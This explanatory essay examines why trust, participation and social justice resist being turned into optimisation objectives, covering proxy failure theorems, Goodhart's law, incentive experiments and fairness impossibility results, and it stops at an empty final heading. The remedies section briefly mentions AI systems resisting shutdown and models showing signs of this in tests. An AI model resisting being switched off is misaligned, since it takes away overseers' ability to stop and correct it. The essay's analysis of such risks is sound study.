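# Can AI Optimise for Trust, Participation and Social Justice?

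## Why trust, participation and social justice are hard to turn into an objective

An optimising system is a procedure, now usually software, that compares possible actions and chooses those that score highest on some quantity, called its objective. A route planner, for example, looks for the route with the shortest travel time. In machine learning, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that raises the score. Both need a rule for ranking outcomes that is exact enough for a computer to apply. A computer can't rank outcomes by how fairly they treat people until someone specifies what to measure.

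Many organisations that use AI systems have loosely defined missions, such as promoting trust, participation or social justice. Trust is willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. Participation means that affected people take part in a decision with some power to change it. Social justice is fairness in who gets what, who receives respect and who has a say. The true goal is what the people responsible for a system care about, including the parts nobody has measured. The system works with a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal, as test scores are for education.

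A hypothetical housing office has 400 flats to let each year and 3,000 households on its list. Its charter promises to earn applicants' trust, give tenants a part in decisions and house people justly. The office buys software to rank applicants and, because its database records the dates of every application and offer, sets the software to minimise the average number of days between the two. The software moves up applicants whose files close quickly, such as those who have complete papers, need only one bedroom and can be reached by phone. A woman who has left a refuge without her documents moves down the list, and if she gives up and withdraws, the average excludes her wait. The average wait falls, and nothing in the database shows that anything went wrong.

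Trust, participation and social justice are hard to turn into an objective for three reasons. First, nobody can observe trust or justice directly. Second, each goal has several parts, and the proxy may miss some of them. Formal models show that hard optimisation can sacrifice the parts left out. Third, the parts conflict. For example, appeal hearings give applicants a say but slow down every offer, and tenants with real power over the letting rules may vote to favour families already in the district over newcomers who need a home more. Better data helps with the first problem and a longer list of measures helps with the second, but neither settles a conflict, because someone still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

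### Whether a measure captures its concept

Social scientists have long worked on the observation problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computing. The paper starts from the construct, an abstraction such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness that researchers can only infer from things they can observe. The inference always rests on assumptions, even when the quantity looks simple. For example, software for the British benefit Universal Credit measured monthly earnings by adding up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

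Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. A valid measure looks plausible, covers the whole concept, agrees with other sound measures of it and does not capture a different concept. It also predicts what it should and supports well-founded beliefs about the concept. The seventh aspect is the consequences of using the measure, which many engineers would not consider part of measurement. Reliability is a separate requirement that similar inputs give similar results. One New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test scores, though his teaching had hardly changed that much.

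These checks now appear in work on current AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that judge other models' answers. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adds feasibility, meaning how much time, money, computing and evaluator effort a measurement takes. Feasibility largely explains the housing office's choice, because dates take no effort to collect, whereas finding out whether applicants can rightly rely on the office would take months of interviews and file checks.

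### Trust

Organisations usually measure trust by asking people whether they trust them, or by counting how many come back. Continued use is the weaker sign. The applicants in the example log in every week because no other office lets flats. Surveys measure trust more directly, but they record applicants' willingness to rely on the office, usually before they know how their case will turn out. Neither method measures whether the office is trustworthy. Someone would have to check whether it keeps to the dates it promises, how many errors are found on appeal, and whether staff correct them.

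The distinction matters once a score becomes an objective. A message on the portal saying that an application is "progressing well" could raise the survey figures without changing the application. Applicants who learn that the ranking rests on faulty income data ought to trust it less, but a system built to raise the trust score would count their lower ratings as a loss, even though those ratings would be more accurate than their earlier ones.

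### Participation

Agencies that report on participation tend to report attendance. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, argued that participation is a matter of power, and that a meeting that gives residents no power is an empty ritual. She took her examples from urban renewal, anti-poverty schemes and Model Cities, a federal programme for poor American neighbourhoods where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use the process to win support or to "cure" the participants. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents hear, speak and perhaps advise while officials keep the right to decide. On the top three, residents negotiate as partners, hold a majority of the decision-making seats, or run the programme themselves.

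A meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, shows how participation can look like a great success when measured by attendance, even when most residents cannot follow the discussion and the result seems unfair. Elected residents, almost all of whom were going to three to five meetings a week, spent an hour on where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan gave four playgrounds to the white district. When black representatives pointed this out, a city official replied with a long technical account of land costs that most of the residents did not understand. The residents then endorsed the plan. Federal observers thought the available money would have allowed a fairer layout.

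Surveys do little better when respondents do not know their options. Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds. Most assumed that a small request had the best chance, and nobody had told them that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

Still, participation on a low rung can change a plan, as consultation did in Denver. Planners there had decided that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein chose her examples to illustrate a typology she meant to be provocative, so they cannot show how often low-rung participation changed anything. She also says that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the residents nor the powerful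 form a single bloc. The second caveat makes the ladder hard to use as an objective, because if tenants disagree among themselves, "more power for tenants" leaves open which tenants should gain it. The rungs also have an order but no distances between them, so software could not tell whether a step from informing to consultation is worth as much as one from placation to partnership.

### Social justice

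Much of the computing literature has measured fairness as parity, meaning that some number should be equal across groups. For the housing office, the number might be each ethnic group's share of offers, or the rate at which the software wrongly marks eligible households as ineligible. Jacobs and Wallach say such measures are appealing because they are quantitative and can be applied to a single system without considering the society around it. Those features are also their weakness. The office could equalise its error rates perfectly and still distribute housing unfairly by putting all its large families in the worst buildings, disrespect applicants by using a form that treats them all as suspected cheats, and deny tenants a say by keeping them off the board that writes the rules.

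Many philosophical accounts of fairness depend on an idea of justice, whether distributive, procedural or representational. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a measure of fairness that leaves out justice cannot fully capture those accounts and would probably do little to remedy historical injustice. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Even among fairness criteria based on parity, some cannot all be met at once. They argue that choosing between these criteria is a choice of values, and that expressing it in mathematical notation hides it from the people it affects most.

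Parity figures are still useful, although equal rates don't prove that a system is just. If the housing office's software wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another, that is good evidence of a fault, and the office would probably never find it without counting.

### Learning the objective from people

Learning from human feedback lets developers of language models avoid writing a definition of a trustworthy answer, because people are supposed to recognise one when they see it. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

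This moves the measurement problem rather than removing it, because the reward model learns what raters approve of at the moment of rating, which may differ from what they would approve of after checking the facts or living with the advice. Behaviour in general is an ambiguous guide to what people want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce the preferences of irrational agents from their behaviour alone. In the housing office, an applicant who accepts the first flat on offer may like it, or may wrongly believe that she would lose her place on the list by refusing. Her recorded choice is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by assuming something about how she reasons.

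### What happens when the measure becomes the target

A poor measure can do limited harm while people use it only for information. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

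Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a training objective is at best a proxy for the true goal, and sets out the statistical version of the law. Let *G* be the true goal and *M* the proxy, and keep only the options whose proxy score is at least some high threshold *q*. Whether raising *q* improves the average true value of the remaining options, E[*G* | *M* ≥ *q*], depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. If extreme discrepancies between *M* and *G* are rare enough, stricter selection keeps finding better options. As they become more common relative to extremes in *G* itself, the link between proxy and goal disappears and further optimisation achieves nothing. In the worst case, the link turns negative and optimising the proxy lowers the average true value. In the housing office, for example, the files with the shortest recorded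 processing times may be ones that somebody misdated.

People also put pressure on a figure when their jobs or budgets depend on it. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated in the 1970s, holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more it is subject to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, managers at an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, and interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes gave burglars lighter punishment for confessing to more burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. Campbell took this evidence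 seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

Measurement can still be worthwhile, depending on how people use the numbers. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, contrasts police who use crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars with managers who use figures to reward and punish. Using figures to diagnose problems can improve the work, while using them to reward and punish invites gaming. An optimiser's objective works like a reward, because the score determines everything the procedure does. A trust survey may therefore be a sensible way for the housing office to find its worst branch but a poor objective for its software to maximise.

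In a 1971 speech, the American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described how organisations lose sight of what they don't measure. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War. It has four steps. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. Fourth, they say that it does not exist. The housing office reaches the second step when it enters 5 for community trust in a planning spreadsheet because the cell cannot stay empty. It reaches the fourth when a manager answers complaints about fairness by pointing to the waiting times.

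### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about optimisation and social goals rest on different kinds of evidence. A mathematical argument can prove that a certain kind of objective must fail under stated assumptions, but it cannot show whether a real housing office meets them. Controlled experiments can show that changing an objective caused a change in behaviour. However, they are often short, and experimenters studying trust have to measure it somehow, so their results are also open to doubts about construct validity, that is, whether the measure captures trust.

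Studies of deployed systems involve real stakes and large numbers of people, but it is hard to separate causes because the objective may change in the same month as the staff, the law or the public mood. Public participation exercises show what a particular group chose after a particular discussion. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether absent people would have agreed and whether the system then follows the choice. Case reports are best for showing step by step how a measure displaced a goal, but they are a bad guide to how often this happens because people usually write them when the outcome is striking.

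## What theory says when part of a goal is left out

The housing office's software moved the woman from the refuge down the list because its objective didn't account for people without papers. But an incomplete objective is often harmless. A route planner that ignores the scenery, for example, still gets people to work on time. Theorists have tried to establish when a system that pursues part of a goal will damage the rest of it, and how severe the damage can be. Recent work on this question starts from a model in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

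### A model of omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. A utility function combines the attributes into a single number, which represents the true goal. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A cost function represents this limit. It rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within the budget. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

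The designer can't write down the whole utility function, so she gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and leaves out the rest, called the omitted attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, always within the budget, until the proxy score approaches the highest value it can reach. The model has no further assumptions about how the machine gets there, so the results apply to any algorithm that optimises the proxy this thoroughly.

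Theorem 1 is that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in that state. The machine could lower it a little, which would free part of the budget without reducing the proxy score, and then use that part to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final. This holds however much people value the omitted attribute, because the machine's choices don't depend on the utility function.

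The paper's worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and omit diversity and well-being.

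Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts from a simple chronological feed, with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares of these values add up to 100, and utility is 16. The table shows how the feed changes as the system raises ad revenue and engagement quality together and offsets this by lowering diversity and well-being together.

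| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small cut in diversity frees enough of the budget to raise ad revenue by about seven times as much. When all four attributes stand at 5, the exchange is one for one. By the time ad revenue has reached 7, each further unit of it requires giving up about seven units of diversity. The trade-off rate, meaning how much of one goal people give up for a unit of another, has reversed, but the proxy does not measure the lost diversity. The last step in the table raises the proxy score by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

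The proxy score rises in every row, so a manager who watched only that score would never see a reason to stop. An evaluator who checked the feed carefully when all four attributes stood at 5 would be right to report a success at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility ends below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

### When the loss is certain

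Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a mistake. If users cared very little about diversity, a feed with none might be the best one available. Theorem 2 therefore identifies when a loss is unavoidable. Its main condition is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the set of states that are feasible (ignoring the floors) and at least that good is closed and bounded. Because the set is bounded, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will eventually make it either infeasible or worse than that level.

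If compactness holds, no incomplete proxy is safe in general. Optimising one will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. If compactness fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy, and one path the machine could take in optimising it, for which this does not happen.

Compactness often holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical conditions, it holds when each attribute yields less extra utility per unit of resources used as it grows. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which returns do not diminish. Two features *x* and *y* can add up to at most 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always adds one to utility, so a machine that maximises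 *y* also maximises utility, and omitting *x* does no harm.

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and real floors may be high. Suppose there are two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy removes all the beauty and leaves both happiness and utility at about 4.25. That is a loss if the starting point was (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a gain if it was (2, 2), where utility is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether utility falls.

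Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility can never fall below zero, every feasible state has at least zero utility, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when the floors are set aside. Yet optimising a proxy can still make things worse when utility has a lower limit. Neth passes the sum *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that keeps every value between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the ranking of states is unchanged and optimising the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner.

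Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. If it holds, optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state (Theorem 1). Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. If it holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example of happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches the results. Neth also applies it to an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers of slightly less significance might improve the department's research, but if its papers have some significance now, no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

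Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but a loss can also occur without it. In the recommendation example, a feed with no diversity can still exceed the starting utility of 16, because spreading the budget evenly over the other three attributes gives about 17.3. The same is true of a feed with no well-being. So neither attribute satisfies the condition on its own, but optimising the proxy removes both and lowers utility to 14.1.

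Minimal Balance is easier to accept if we think of features as parties negotiating over a fixed budget. Neth compares the omitted features to unrepresented parties, and argues that the best bargain would still give them something. In the housing office the comparison is almost literal, because the omitted attributes mostly belong to applicants who have no seat on the board.

The balance conditions also require less precision about value, which helps with goals such as justice. Compactness requires utility to be measured on a numerical scale with meaningful distances. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only a best state. A housing office can therefore accept Actual Balance by judging that its present lettings are better than any system without fairness, and it doesn't have to give fairness a number.

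Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best feasible utility minus the utility reached by optimising the proxy, and actual proxy loss as present utility minus the utility reached by optimising the proxy. With happiness and beauty, the best feasible utility is about 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). The office or government concerned should pay to measure beauty and optimise the full utility function if the expense is equivalent to less than 2.4 units of utility. If it starts from (2, 2), it could easily overlook the case for doing so, because the proxy seems to be working.

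These results have two limits. They describe the long run and do not indicate when proxy failure will begin, that is, when pushing the proxy further will start to make the true goal worse. They also assume that there is a correct way to trade attributes against each other, which people who believe some options are incommensurable would dispute.

### Every attribute counted at the wrong rate

An obvious response is to measure more. If the feed's designers had added diversity and well-being to the objective, Theorem 1 would no longer apply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines this case using "tradeoff proxies". A tradeoff proxy depends on every attribute that people care about and rises with each of them. It can differ from human values only in how much of one attribute it trades for another.

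Optimising such a proxy always leads towards the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. This is an advantage, but the frontier may contain some very bad states. The paper proves that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, every point on the frontier, including the one people value least, is the top-scoring state for some tradeoff proxy.

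For instance, suppose the designers in the recommendation example use a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. They give ad revenue and engagement quality each seven times the weight of diversity or well-being. The optimum is then 7, 7, 1 and 1, with a utility of 16. Although the designers have measured every attribute, the feed is no better than the chronological one they started with. A still more lopsided proxy would give the whole budget to ad revenue, for a utility of 10, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes.

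In the paper's example, an AI system buys the ingredients and prepares the meals for a restaurant. The system has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. The owners want a compromise between the two, but some such objectives are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

Errors about a single state can be just as serious. In another example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a system controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet optimising it leads to the crash. The paper also proves that, for worlds that vary continuously, any test of agreement with human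 values that allows some error, however small, will pass some catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the value function at the worst possible state.

These results prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as the paper states. The spike is an unnatural function, and according to the paper, the most natural proxies that pass a strict test are probably well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. A distribution that favours simple functions is a plausible candidate, but the probability it gives to a particular function depends on the choice of reference computer, and nobody has settled which choice fits real training.

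An organisation with several goals still has to worry in practice about setting the wrong trade-off rates between them. For example, a housing office that adds trust and fairness scores to its software has no obvious way to check the weights on those scores before it sees the results.

### People who work to a measure

Economists had already studied a version of this problem among employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication.

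In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. She receives a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on the test result. If she puts some effort into both, the best rate for the school is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for higher-order thinking. The C terms describe how the teacher's costs rise with effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort she withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit she puts into basic skills. The numerator is the net gain from a little more effort on basic skills. The denominator reduces the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 2, an hour on higher-order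 thinking is worth 3, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces 0.8 of an hour on higher-order thinking. The net gain is 2 − (0.8 × 3) = −0.4, so the school should not pay a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result: a fixed price is the best way to pay a building contractor when the homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that a job done with neither is worth nothing to her. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows her wishes. Any bonus for punctuality gives him a reason to move all his effort there. The result holds even if he has no fear of financial risk. According to Baskin's article *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*, Holmstrom said in his 2016 lecture that low incentives or none might be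 best when a task is hard to measure.

This advice assumes that a worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Software will not, because an optimiser does nothing useful without an objective. The multitask result therefore applies directly to the housing officers, whose managers could stop rewarding them for short waiting times, but it does not show how to configure the software safely.

Tests of the theory on people have given mixed results. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) set out to reconcile the model with evidence that often failed to support it. In an earlier version of their work, workers paid for each item they finished produced better work than workers on a flat wage, which is the opposite of what the simple model predicts. Workers may reasonably suspect that an employer who counts their output carefully is also checking its quality.

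Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tried to remove that suspicion in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. They studied 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five firms in Fujian, China. The firms inspected quality only lightly and could not trace a fault to the worker responsible. The researchers offered bonuses for quantity worth about 40% of base pay, and secretly hired inspectors to check every item and record who had made it. Hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

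The average combines very different results for two groups of workers. Workers on a flat wage raised their output by 29.0%, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers who already earned piece rates raised their output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 also reports a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers. According to the researchers, the bonus had little effect on piece-rate workers because they were already producing close to their limit.

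Hong and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies found so little damage because, in most of them, the workers knew their employer could see the unrewarded part of the job. Windscreen fitters on piece rates, for example, had to replace faulty windscreens at their own cost. When a journal paid its referees to report promptly, their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the results it rewarded without harming the others that researchers measured.

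So the field evidence challenges the claim that people always neglect unrewarded work, but supports the narrower claim that they neglect it when nobody can see it. The evidence is less reassuring about software. A windscreen fitter has a reputation and a bill to worry about, but a ranking program responds to hidden quality only if its developers include quality in the objective.

Employees in these models know what their employer wants but respond to what the employer pays for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described a further step, value capture, in which people adopt a simplified metric as their own goal. A housing manager who has spent five years reducing the average wait may come to believe that good housing service means a short wait. Neth treats proxy failure as one explanation of why value capture is often bad. Value capture may also make proxy failure harder to correct, because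 the person who ought to notice the loss no longer sees it as one.

### Remedies and what they require

The simplest remedy in theory is to forbid the machine to change anything that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in a well-chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. The possible gain depends on how much of the budget is left for the attributes in the proxy. The chronological feed uses 98 of its 100 units on diversity and well-being, so with those fixed the system cannot raise utility above 16. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 each, the system could have used the spare budget to raise ad revenue and engagement quality from 1 to 5 each, and utility would have risen from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to stop a machine from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

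Another remedy is for a person to review the state of the world at regular intervals and give the machine a new proxy, leave the old one in place or switch the machine off. The person chooses attributes by their sensitivity, the extra utility that an attribute yields per unit of cost. In the feed, ad revenue starts with seven times the sensitivity of diversity, so the designers' original proxy is the right one at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is 20, the highest possible. No choice of two attributes would improve it further, so the designers should stop.

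The guarantee depends on the machine lowering an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this because a machine that may waste resources could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and must not obstruct their attempts to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the machine holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state.

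Neth replies that these remedies require the measurements whose absence caused the problem. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so all of them must be measurable. Calculating sensitivities requires knowing how true utility responds to each attribute, and holding the omitted attributes fixed requires detecting when they change. An organisation that could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy. Using several proxies, as some machine-learning researchers do, has the same weakness, because they may all omit an attribute that nobody can measure.

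Stopping early requires less information, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Under the policy that Neth calls chill optimization, they let the machine run until things seem to be getting worse, stop it, look for a better proxy and start again. In the feed example, they would stop at 20 if they noticed the decline immediately. Researchers who train models against a learned reward have found a similar rise and fall, so the pattern is not limited to the toy example.

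The harm may be hard to notice, because it may appear years later or in an attribute that nobody watches. Utility may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and people might then stop a system that was helping. Neth adds that institutions sometimes have legal reasons to carry on, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Current language models have shown some signs of such resistance in tests, though it is unclear how much of their behaviour is role-play. Value capture is also a problem, because early stopping relies on people whose own judgement of success has not shifted towards the proxy.

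A quantilizer, a design that Taylor proposed in 2016, weakens optimisation by picking at random from the top share of the options, such as the top 10%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends research on designs of this kind. With the faulty railway proxy, a maximiser always chooses the crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of the four settings chooses the crash half the time and the best setting the other half, so the average value to people rises from 0 to 0.45. That risk of a crash would still be unacceptable, but if there were thousands of good settings and one faulty value, the same method would make a crash very unlikely.

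Quantilizers help less when the high-scoring options all share a fault. In the recommendation example, any feed with a proxy score of 13 or more has at most 15.5 of its 100 units of budget left for diversity and well-being. Choosing at random among such feeds would avoid the exact maximum but still leave little budget for either. Someone also has to choose the size of the top share, and the right size depends on how common bad options are among the high scores.

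Constraints are more promising where people can recognise an unacceptable result but can't say exactly how good a result is. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that instead of maximising a single number, designers should imitate the legal system, which prohibits some conduct and reacts quickly to new abuses. They accept that a single objective may be enough for a simple task such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner.

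In the feed example, if the designers require diversity and well-being to stay at 3 or above, the system stops with ad revenue and engagement quality at about 6.4 each, and utility is 18.8. Any common minimum from 1 to 7 leaves utility at 16 or higher, so even a rough guess protects users from a loss. But the designers need a way to tell when an attribute falls below the minimum, and an attribute that nobody thought to protect can still fall to its floor. Kloumann and Tygert also warn that boundaries work less well when too many people push against them, and an optimiser pushes against every boundary that limits its score.

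Limits on what a system may do are easier to check than its effects on trust or justice. The housing office could forbid its software to lower anyone's rank because of missing papers, and an auditor could test this with made-up files. The office could also limit which decisions the software makes. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best to put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. On that principle, the software would schedule viewings and chase overdue repairs, where speed is the main concern, and housing officers on a fixed salary would decide whose need is most urgent.

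## What theory says when goals conflict or cannot be compared

Even an organisation that could measure everything it cares about exactly and for free would have to choose between conflicting goals. The best-known proofs concern fairness, where several reasonable definitions cannot be satisfied together.

### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

Suppose the housing office starts using software that predicts which applicants will fall into rent arrears within a year, and the office asks applicants flagged by the software to find a guarantor. Two districts, North and South, have 1,000 applicants each. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who will fall into arrears, is 50% in North and 20% in South. In both districts, 80% of the software's flags are correct, and it flags 80% of the people who will fall into arrears.

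| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Will fall into arrears | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Will pay on time | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable payers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A reliable payer in North is four times as likely to need a guarantor as one in South, although the software does equally well in both districts on the two measures the office chose. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that some such gap is unavoidable. Her equation is

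FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable payers whom the software flags. The base rate is p, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of true cases that the software misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both districts, FPR must vary with p/(1 − p), which is 1 in North and 0.25 in South.

The office can only move the inequality from one measure to another. It could set the false positive rate at 5% in both districts and keep 80% of flags correct, but the software would then find only 100 of the 500 people in North who will fall into arrears. Or it could accept a false positive rate of 20% in both districts and still find 80% of the people who will fall into arrears, but then half the flags in South would be wrong.

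Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of those who received it went on to reoffend. Both were right. In Chouldechova's Florida data, the reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

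In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% turn out to be true cases. Balance for the positive class means that true cases receive the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who are not true cases.

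Suppose the average score of true cases, *x*, and the average score of the others, *y*, are each the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, where *p* is the group's base rate. Rearranging gives *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

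The proof applies whether a computer or a person produces the scores, so a housing officer who estimated the same probabilities by hand would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

They also prove that all three conditions can nearly hold only when the data are close to one of the two exceptions. In practice, a lot depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. If the base rates in the two districts were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few applicants would have grounds to complain. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that nearly satisfied the incompatible criteria once a small disparity was acceptable. The conflict is serious when base rates differ widely, and wide differences are often what made people worry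 about fairness in the first place.

### How much the impossibility results matter

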